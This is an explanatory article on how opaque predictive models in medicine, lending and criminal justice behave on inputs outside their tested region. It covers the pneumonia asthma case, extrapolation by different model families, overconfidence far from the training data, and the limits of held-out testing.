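# Opaque predictive models in high-stakes decisions: unexpected outputs on untested inputs, and how to bound them

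## What makes a model opaque, and what testing it covers

A predictive model is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a score, such as the chance that a patient will die or that a borrower will default. Hospitals, banks and courts use these scores to decide whom to admit, whom to lend to and whom to release. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot read and check the whole model because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An opaque model can do well on every test its makers run and still give a dangerous score to a case unlike those in the tests.

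In the standard example, from the mid-1990s, physicians and machine-learning researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. The team trained several kinds of model on hospital records, and neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the usual statistical method. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

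The team was alarmed by a rule from a different model. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that learns if-then rules, for instance that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. From the pneumonia records, the program also learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors the team asked thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that they probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to pick patients for home treatment could have sent home the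 people whom intensive care was saving.

The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because the rule learner had; nobody read the rule out of a network. The 2015 account uses the word "certainly" for this inference, and Caruana's later account uses "pretty sure". Retellings tend to obscure that it was an inference, and *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) states it as fact. The inference is a good one, because it would be wrong only if a flexible model had missed a pattern that cruder models found.

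Logistic regression, the model the team preferred, had learned the same thing, but its asthma effect sat in one visible weight, which anyone could change from negative to zero or to a positive number. The right value is unclear because the records do not show how asthmatics fare without intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes an editing tool for readable models, sets the effect to zero and calls the edit conservative because the true risk may well be above average.

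The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks too, by retraining without asthmatics or dropping the feature. They rejected the networks because of other faults that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment, and that the networks could have learned that pregnancy is protective. The worry was sound. Two decades later, a readable additive model fitted to pneumonia records from the same project showed similar suspicious patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s rule learner had not revealed those patterns, so one readable model can't be relied on to show everything another has learned.

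Reading a model also requires someone who can tell a fault from a surprising but correct result. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), clinicians estimated the risk of patient groups defined by learned rules, and the researchers looked for large disagreements between those estimates and the data. One disagreement revealed a hidden factor, whether the patient was on a breathing tube. In others, the clinicians seem to have overestimated the danger of old age.

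By choosing logistic regression, the team probably gave up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where models predicted any "dire outcome" (death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care) and were tested on 686 patients. Logistic regression scored 0.774 with 1,601 training cases but 0.828 with only 1,200, and the researchers suspect that their method of selecting variables caused the lower score. The rule learner reached 0.851. On the larger dataset, where the target was death alone, the neural networks outscored logistic regression by only about 0.02.

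### Functions, scores and tests

A model of this kind is a function that takes a list of features and returns a score. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), the features were 46 findings about each of 14,199 hospital patients, such as age, asthma and blood acidity. The researchers randomly selected 9,847 patients as training data, on which each method adjusted the numbers inside its function until the scores fitted the outcomes. They kept the other 4,352 patients for a held-out test, which measures a model on cases from the same source that were not used in training.

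Such tests commonly use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. It depends only on the order of the scores, and because it is an average, a grave error about one patient barely changes it. In the 686-patient test, 79 patients had a dire outcome, and moving one of them from the very top of the risk ranking to the very bottom would lower the AUC by at most 1/79, or about 0.013.

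Many risk models add up their terms on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression has the form

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability of death, each x is a feature and each b a weight. A probability of 10% is a logit of about −2.2. Adding 1 raises the probability to 23%, and adding 1 again raises it to 45%. A negative weight on asthma subtracts the same amount from the logit of every asthmatic, whatever else is true of them.

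Real risks are often not so regular. A function is nonlinear when the effect of a feature changes along its range. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous when very low or very high, so the clinicians on the 1997 study divided it into six ranges with the normal one in the middle. Features interact when the effect of one depends on another, as in the rule about patients under 23, where youth counts only together with enough oxygen. Logistic regression captures nonlinearity and interactions only if its developers add terms for them, and the 1997 version had nine interaction terms.

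A neural network forms its own combinations of the inputs. The 1997 network had eight hidden units, each of which took a weighted sum of all the inputs and passed it through a nonlinear function. The output combined the eight results. The network had roughly 600 weights, and no single weight represented the effect of asthma, which was spread across all eight units and could differ from patient to patient.

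### Nonlinear, too complex to read, secret

People call models "black boxes" for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Her definition does not include nonlinearity, and her own example shows that a nonlinear model can be simple. A learning program called CORELS produced a model of re-arrest after release that consists of three rules and a default. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model is nonlinear because its predictions jump at certain ages and the effect of age depends on criminal record, yet a judge can check all of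 it in a minute.

A linear model is not always readable either. The logistic regression in the 2005 pneumonia study used 102 variables. When many variables measure related things, the sign of any one weight no longer has a clear meaning.

Secrecy is independent of both. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it fairly well if the company published the model. On data from one Florida county, the three rules had similar error rates. Because COMPAS is secret and uses more than 130 factors, a clerk's typing error can change someone's score without anybody noticing.

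Publishing COMPAS would make it transparent, if Rudin is right about what it contains. Publishing the pneumonia networks would not have helped, because the team that owned them had every weight and still could not say what the networks had learned.

### Three ways to leave the tested region

A model's tested region is the part of the input space that the training and test data cover well enough to show how the model behaves there. How much coverage is enough is a judgement, and the region has no sharp edge. Prediction outside it is extrapolation. A held-out test provides little evidence about extrapolation, because a random split puts the same kinds of patients, from the same hospitals and months, in both the training and test sets.

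The simplest kind of untested input has a value that does not appear in the data. The 1997 study covered ages 18 to 106, so a child's age would be outside its range. Values can also be missing from the middle of a range. The database recorded both normal and missing findings as zero, and Caruana and colleagues later discovered that it contained no patients with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a true pulse of 80, which is normal, the model would receive a value that was absent from its training data.

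A case can also fall outside the region because it combines ordinary values in a way the data doesn't include. Of the 46 pneumonia features, 28 have just two possible values. Those 28 alone allow 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations, and 14,199 patients can cover at most about one in 19,000 of them. Many of the remaining combinations make no medical sense, but many others are plausible. For example, a 20-year-old nursing-home resident with heart failure and a clear chest X-ray has no unusual value for any single feature, but may have no counterpart in the data. The output for such a patient is easier to understand with logistic regression without interaction terms, because the weights determine it and people can inspect them. A neural network's output depends on how its hidden units combine for that patient.

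The asthma case differs from both of these because using the model to decide whom to send home would have changed how the data come about. The records included plenty of ordinary asthmatics, and the model's score for them was correct as long as doctors kept treating them as before. Every outcome in the data depended on treatment, but treatment was not one of the model's inputs. An asthmatic whom the model sends home is therefore outside the tested region, even though every recorded value looks familiar. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes this as confounding by the treatment policy. Whether the learned pattern is a fault thus depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the pattern.

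The researchers knew of the gap in general terms. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach assumed that a patient at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. They could not test this assumption on inpatient records, and they considered it unethical to run a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital. But no one could tell from the stated assumption alone that it failed for asthmatics.

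Even the 2005 study, which included people whom doctors had treated at home, could not fully test its network's recommendations. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom only five had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

Changes of this kind can also have causes other than the model's own use. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes an experiment with networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers assembled training sets of equal size from two hospital systems and varied only how much more common pneumonia was in one system than in the other. When it was equally common in both, AUC on held-out images from the two systems was 0.739. When the imbalance was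 severe, AUC rose to 0.899, presumably because the network could recognise which hospital an image came from and use that to predict pneumonia. This cue didn't help on images from a third hospital system, where the same network's AUC was only 0.641.

Finding the hidden conditions in advance is still a research problem. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) searches the notes of intensive-care patients for reasons behind the decision to ventilate. Software deletes one medical concept from a patient's notes and recalculates how likely the treatment was. The method found medically plausible factors, but even highly relevant ones appear in the notes of only a minority of patients, and a doctor who acts on a hunch may not write it down.

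### What makes a decision high-stakes

A domain is high-stakes here when errors do serious harm, are hard to reverse and are often noticed late. The first two are obvious when a patient dies at home or a prisoner is wrongly refused parole, but late detection is easier to overlook. Rudin recounts that during the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model rated the air as good while other models showed it to be dangerous and people could see ash on their cars. A wrong hospital admission score is harder to notice, because some patients whom doctors correctly send home will die anyway. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

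In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues calculated how many patients a future study would need to show that logistic regression and another of their models really differed in the share of predicted survivors who died. Where the calculation gave an answer, it ranged from about 27,000 to 2.6 million patients, so the wait could be long.

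## What flexible models do outside their training data

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data points, and they can differ by any amount elsewhere. Gorard, Hakim and Juno (2026) point out in *BEACONS* that a neural network trained on one region is not guaranteed to even approximate the right function beyond it. A trained model still returns a number for every input. Outside the tested region, that number depends on the type of function its developers chose and how they trained it.

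*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares a sine wave with a degree-nine polynomial that imitates it. Between −π and π the two curves differ by about 1% at most. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π. High-degree polynomials tend to diverge like this because their large terms cancel only within a limited range, and beyond it the highest power outgrows the rest.

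If observations are noisy, testing within the range may not reveal which curve is the true one. Suppose that two candidate functions typically differ by ε over the training range, and that n observations each carry normally distributed noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any method of choosing between the two will, for at least one of them, give the right answer with a probability of at most

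Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 observations and a difference one hundredth the size of the noise, the limit is 69%, not far above the 50% of a coin toss. The result applies to held-out tests as much as to any other method. A million observations would separate this pair, but other pairs lie closer together.

Choosing between the sine and the polynomial requires an assumption about the process that produced the data. In the same paper, a neural network fitted to the sine had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received the sine and cosine of x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both places. If the polynomial had been the true process, the second network's error would have been about 100%. The sine and cosine inputs helped because the researchers knew that the process was periodic.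 Gorard and colleagues rely on similar knowledge to derive error limits outside the training region for certain physics equations. Each of these equations determines how smooth its solution is everywhere, but no such equation is known for loan default or death from pneumonia.

### Two default models that agree up to a debt ratio of 60

Suppose a bank predicts default partly from an applicant's debt ratio, the percentage of income that goes to debt payments, and none of its past borrowers had a ratio above 60. Two models agree for every ratio up to 60, and at 60 both give a 50% chance of default, a logit of 0. For each point above 60, model A's logit rises by 0.1 and model B's falls by 0.1. A decision tree has no data to split above 60, so its prediction stays the same as at 60.

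| Debt ratio | Model A | Model B | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 80 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50% |

Models A and B give the same score for every one of the bank's records, so no test on those records can distinguish them. But model B rates someone who spends their whole income on debt payments as an excellent credit risk.

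The same training program could produce either model. In a ReLU neural network, each unit outputs the larger of zero and its weighted input. One unit might compute max(0, ratio − 60), which is zero for every past borrower. Training changes a weight only to the extent that it affects errors on the training data, so this unit's weight in the final score stays at its random starting value, which could be +0.1 in one run and −0.1 in the next. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. With enough of it, this weight would end up near zero and the network would flatten out like the tree, so a technical setting that nobody chose with debt ratios in mind can change who gets a loan.

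*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) describes the role of training more generally, building on a formula by Domingos. In that formula, a network's output for a new input equals its output before training plus a weighted sum of corrections from the training cases. A training case has a large weight if small changes to the network's parameters affect its output and the new input's output in similar ways. Two cases can be similar in this sense without looking alike. If a new input has no such similarity to any training case, its output remains the value produced by the random starting weights. The paper's proofs assume smooth functions and so exclude ReLU networks, but the idle unit in the example shows the same thing happening in a ReLU network.

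A few loans just above the old limit would quickly show which of the two models is more accurate, since at a ratio of 70 one predicts 73 defaults per hundred loans and the other 27. Aguilar and colleagues show that when two functions nearly agree inside a range and diverge steadily outside it, even a narrow band of data from just outside can be more useful for choosing between them than all the data inside. The same uncertainty would then apply to loans above the new limit.

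### How each family continues a curve

A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces, which may slope, joined at their edges. The outermost pieces continue forever at the same slope because there are no data beyond them to create another bend. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the curve y = x² between −3 and 3, then evaluated them as far as −6 and 6. The true curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3. A ReLU network that continues at that slope follows the line 6x − 9, which reaches 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and the gap keeps growing as x increases.

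Networks with saturating units level off outside their training range. A sigmoid unit, for instance, has a lower and an upper limit, so a network that adds up a fixed number of them has limits too. In the x² experiment, the sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in its training range was 9. Saturation therefore bounds the output, but the bound can be far from any value in the data, and its position depends on which units are active at that end.

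A network can extrapolate differently from its individual units. The GELU unit, which is common in current language models, grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other. But Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides, because they contained units that faced in opposite directions.

ReLU networks can also extrapolate correctly when the true function is itself made of straight pieces, like the absolute value of x, and the data include every bend, because the last piece of the network is then the right continuation. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its data only when it has the same structure as the process that generated them. But a model without that structure can still produce outputs close to the true values. By their own account, a saturating network stays close to a function that also levels off, even if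 it learned nothing about the region. A developer who doesn't know the true function can't tell whether the model's outputs will be close or far off.

Decision trees divide the inputs into boxes, called leaves, and return one value for each. A tree ensemble averages or adds up many trees. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that once a feature is beyond its last split, every further value falls into the same outermost leaf, so the ensemble keeps returning what it learned at the edge. This constant prediction is much less alarming than one that rises or falls without limit, but it is wrong whenever the real risk continues to rise. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) describes attempts to forecast corn yields in Iowa with random forests, which average their trees and so cannot predict a yield outside the range of past yields. The forests did no better than linear regression.

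A flat response can have causes other than extrapolation. The tree-based models in the shipping study responded too weakly to hypothetical changes. Extrapolation probably contributed, but its effect was too small to be the only cause.

Newer models can have the same limitation as trees. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many datasets so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Aguilar and colleagues gave it data on x² for x between 1 and 2 and asked for predictions for x up to 10. Its predictions stayed within the range of outcomes it had been given and were off by about 85%, even after the researchers put the data on a logarithmic scale, where the true relation is a straight line.

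A Gaussian process predicts from nearby data points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Far from the data, its predictions return to a value that its developer set in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) uses this property to build decision trees whose predictions do not simply stay constant outside the training data. As inputs move away from the data, the prediction and uncertainty in each leaf approach their preset values, so the model at least becomes less certain.

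Most methods for attaching an uncertainty range to a prediction do not widen the range enough when inputs differ from the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 of these methods on seven engineering datasets. Each range was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. On randomly selected test cases, the methods with a statistical guarantee achieved at least 94.6% on every dataset. On harder cases, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, the 11 methods that always give a range contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

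Each family of methods failed in a way that matched its predictions. The ranges from tree-based methods stopped changing at the edge of the data, while those from Gaussian processes covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the whole spread of outcomes. Lawal and colleagues also found that the improvement from tuning a method on the training data was almost unrelated to improvement on the hardest cases.

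### Near-certain predictions far from the data

In the debt-ratio example, model A becomes more certain as the ratio grows. If a clerk typed 600 instead of 60, the logit would be 54 and the predicted chance of default would be almost exactly 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers generally behave this way if the input is large enough.

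Their theorem concerns a network that computes a score f for each of K classes and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which the probability of class k is

exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Multiplying all the features of almost any input by a number α makes the network's probability for one class approach 1 as α grows without limit.

The proof follows the points αx along a straight line from the origin through x as α grows. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear in each one. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so the line crosses a finite number of borders and then stays in one region. In that region, every class score changes at a constant rate along the line. The lead of the score with the highest rate over the others grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns this growing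 lead into a probability near 1. With two classes, the lead is the logit.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, because the gap between their scores would then not grow. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition, unless its output were constant anyway. The words "almost any" also exclude certain exceptional directions. These exceptions matter for tables of patients or borrowers, where an error often affects only one feature. In that case, the same argument works only if the last linear piece has a slope in that feature. If weight decay has flattened the slope, the probability does not change.

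The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which excludes yes-or-no features and pixels. An income or laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large, but that may or may not be enough to make the model certain, because the theorem doesn't specify how far from the training data an input must be.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until an image classifier was 99.9% confident about what they showed. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the multiplied images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers also tested them with those values cut back to the range. On each of the four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images, so limiting each input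 value does not by itself prevent false certainty.

One attempted fix was to train the network to give every class the same probability on noise images, after searching near each image for the version that produced the most confidence. On digits, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but on a dataset with 100 kinds of object it stayed at 9.9. The theorem still applies to these networks because they are still made of flat pieces.

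Some architectures do not become highly confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network, for example, has units that respond only to inputs close to stored training points. Hein and colleagues prove that, far from all of those points, the network gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

### Drift towards a constant

The same experiments suggest that networks are not always so confident on strange inputs. The digit classifier's average confidence was 46% on noise images that had not been enlarged or altered, compared with 99% on real digits. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that this is part of a general pattern in which the outputs of deep networks tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant is close to the best answer possible without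 seeing the input. For a classifier, that best answer is the share of each class in the training data, and for a network that predicts a number with squared error, it is the average outcome.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces, skin lesions from patients in other countries and product reviews from other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did so, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is probably less confident about those to begin with.

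Kang and colleagues examined the signals inside neural networks to explain why the outputs drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. Each layer multiplies its incoming signal by weights and adds a fixed number, called a bias. The weights respond mostly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant, meaning the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data.

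They also report exceptions. When they altered digit images to mislead the network, its internal signals grew and its predictions moved away from the constant. Another network's age estimates drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the photographs, but rose when they added speckled noise, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong response if it resembles something the network uses as a cue.

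These findings do not contradict the theorem. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to outputs with fixed limits, layers that normalise the signal, and large numbers of inputs. Fixed limits cannot explain the difference in classifiers, because the theorem is about probabilities, which always have limits. Normalisation does not fully explain it either, since Kang and colleagues saw the signals shrink in networks without it. Normalisation does matter for very large inputs, because the theorem's assumptions do not hold for a network with a layer that rescales the signal for each input separately.

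How the inputs depart from the training data better explains why the two results differ. Hein and colleagues considered inputs whose values grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles every score, so scaling an input up far enough outweighs any initial shrinkage in the scores. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what images showed while keeping pixel values within their usual range, and their mathematical analysis also limits the size of the inputs. An X-ray from an unfamiliar machine is closer to their experiments, while a laboratory value in the wrong unit, in a table of a few dozen measurements, is closer to Hein and colleagues' theorem. None of the eight datasets Kang and colleagues used was a table of this kind, and neither result predicts the output for an unusual combination of ordinary values.

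A drift towards the constant can be unsafe. If 5% of a bank's past borrowers defaulted, a network that falls back on the average will predict a 5% chance of default even for an applicant very unlike them, and the bank may well approve the loan. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in some respects than an absurd prediction, because a plausible number in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion.

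Kang and colleagues show how a designer can make use of the drift. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible decision, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for any one of them is −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages declines. These networks declined more often as the inputs became stranger. Ordinary classifiers, whose training gave them no reason to learn that option, almost never declined.

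### Gaps inside the range of every feature

As the pneumonia records showed, a case can lie outside the tested region even when each of its values is ordinary. Rocha and colleagues estimate how finely a ReLU network must divide the inputs in order to follow a curved function. To keep the error below ε, each piece can be only about √ε wide along every feature, so a function of d features needs roughly

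(1/ε)^(d/2)

pieces. If ε is 0.01, that means 10 pieces for one feature, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. Even if a million borrowers all fell into different pieces, they would occupy only one in every 10,000. In the rest, the network extends the flat pieces it has, just as it does beyond the edge of the data.

Unusual cases are also more common than they seem. Suppose a record has 46 independent features, and each patient has a 90% chance of an unremarkable value on any one of them. Fewer than one patient in a hundred would be unremarkable on all 46, and few of the others would share the same combination of unusual values.

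These calculations exaggerate the problem for the typical case. Real features are not independent (people with high incomes tend to have larger loans, for example), so most new cases fall near old ones. The true risk also may not curve in every direction. Models therefore do well on held-out tests despite the empty space.

Average performance also often drops only slightly when the population changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of the same general kind as TabPFN on groups that differed from the training data. In one dataset, for example, the models predicted high levels of lead in children's blood, and the test group differed from the training group in household poverty. The paper reports that all nine models did worse on the new groups, losing between 0.003 and 0.060 in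 AUC, although its own breakdown also includes a few slight gains. These small changes in the average are reassuring about whole groups, but they don't show that predictions are reliable for the few people with extreme scores.

Interactions are what can make the scores in the gaps extreme. Suppose the bank also records how much of their credit card limit applicants use, as a percentage, and that it has always refused anyone whose debt ratio and card use add up to more than 100. Its records include debt ratios up to 60 and card use up to 100, but never both together. A ReLU network may contain a unit that computes

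max(0, debt ratio + card use − 100)

This unit is zero for every past borrower, so once again the data do not determine its weight. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 55 and card use of 95, the unit outputs 50. If the rest of the score adds up to a logit of 0, the predicted chance of default is 99.3% with a weight of 0.1 and 0.7% with a weight of −0.1. Both of the applicant's values are within their usual ranges, so checking each one separately would not flag the applicant.

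Tree ensembles can also produce new extremes in gaps in the training data, although their output is constant beyond the last split on each feature. How extreme the output can be depends on how the ensemble combines its trees. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) defines a random forest as the average of its trees and a gradient boosting machine as their sum. A gradient boosting machine can therefore exceed the highest value that any single one of its trees returns, but a random forest can't.

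Suppose a boosted model starts at a logit of −3, and six of its trees each add 1 when a different warning sign is present. If no past borrower had more than two of the signs, the model gave those borrowers at most a 27% chance of default. An applicant with all six signs gets a logit of 3, or 95%. This extreme score may well be right, since six warning signs are probably worse than two. But six features that each seemed mildly protective in the records can likewise add up to a near-certain prediction of repayment, even though no past borrower had all six.

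## What held-out tests and after-the-fact explanations can show

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 3,000 held-out cases and finds no dangerous error. If the model fails on a share p of all cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean cases the limit is about one in 1,000, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of endoscopic operations without a death.

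The limit applies only to future cases from the same source. Suppose the model fails 1,000 times in a million decisions, and every failure falls on a group that makes up 1% of patients. That group accounts for 10,000 of the decisions, so the model fails on one in ten of them. At another hospital, where the group makes up 20% of patients, the same model would fail 20,000 times in a million.

The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a failure, but a single outcome rarely shows whether a risk score was wrong. Most asthmatics in the pneumonia records survived, so low risk scores for them counted as correct in a held-out test.

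More test cases tighten the limit, but they cannot cover every possible input. If a developer divides each of 20 features into ten bands, the input space has 10²⁰ cells. A computer running a million cases a second would need about three million years to test each cell once, and nobody would know the right answer in most of them. Real cases occupy far fewer cells, and a simple model may not need a test in each one. With an opaque model, it is unclear how far a good result in one cell applies to the next. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US workshop report, lists the lack of adequate coverage measures as a weakness of testing.

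### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers met this problem earlier in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to appear in tests of one copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

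Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A lending model resembles this exception, since a computer can score thousands of applicants in a second. But they point out that a tester must also determine whether each answer is right, and a bank may need years to learn whether a borrower will repay. The supply of past cases with known outcomes therefore limits the test more than computing time does.

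Many decisions do not require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a bank needs about 30,000 test cases with no failures. A large lender may well have that many cases.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

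t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If cases take the place of hours, 3,000 clean cases give only an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean too.

Greater confidence has to come from other knowledge. An engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes can infer that it will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers normally can't reason this way about software, because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of a known stress. A neural network's output usually changes continuously with its numeric inputs, but unless someone knows how steeply it can change, a good result on one input is weak evidence about nearby inputs.

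Repairing each fault as it appears helps less over time. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, which is a particular worry with neural networks because retraining can change every weight.

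### Equal test scores, different models

In the debt-ratio example, models A and B had identical test results but gave opposite predictions above a ratio of 60. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar differences between models built for practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Such a procedure has no way to select the models that also behave well outside the test data.

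In one case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts, every six hours, whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three network designs and trained each with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the held-out test, all 15 versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that is higher when a model catches more true cases with fewer false alarms.

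The researchers then altered the test records in two ways that should have little to do with a patient's kidney function. They moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day and also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Staff usually order a broad set of tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so a network can use the pattern of tests to infer what the staff already suspect.

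On the altered records, performance fell and the versions' scores spread further apart. Two versions differed only in their random seed, but one's risk estimates changed far more than the other's. Many estimates crossed the alarm threshold, mostly at different times or for different patients in the two versions. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, so even a good model's estimates might change a little. But a version they trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, which suggests that relying on clock time had not improved accuracy.

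The same thing happened with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs and differ only in the random seed of the last training stage. Their AUC varied more from network to network on 287 photographs from a type of camera not used in the training photographs than on 3,712 ordinary test photographs. The smaller number of photographs from the new camera type probably does not explain the difference (p = 0.007).

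Comparing models trained with different seeds would not have exposed the asthma rule. Learning the rule made a model more accurate on the pneumonia records, so accurate models would tend to share it. The comparison can expose only faults that the data don't determine, because only those vary with the seed.

Later work has measured how many patients such differences affect. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained a group of 50 networks for each combination of medical image dataset and network design. Networks in the same group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments, only two were significantly less accurate than the best in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on which network was used ranged from 1.2% in one group of blood-cell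 networks to 50% in one group of breast-ultrasound networks.

In these figures, an image counts as affected even if only one of the 50 networks disagrees. In one breast-ultrasound group, the networks' accuracy differed by up to 16%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The networks may still not have been equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect the difference.

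Lockfisch and colleagues recommend that hospitals combine the votes of several networks and refer a case to a doctor when too few of them agree. This method improved both accuracy and stability in their experiments, but it cannot catch the images that all 50 networks got wrong. Littlewood and Strigini had described a similar problem with programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written independently tend to fail on the same ones.

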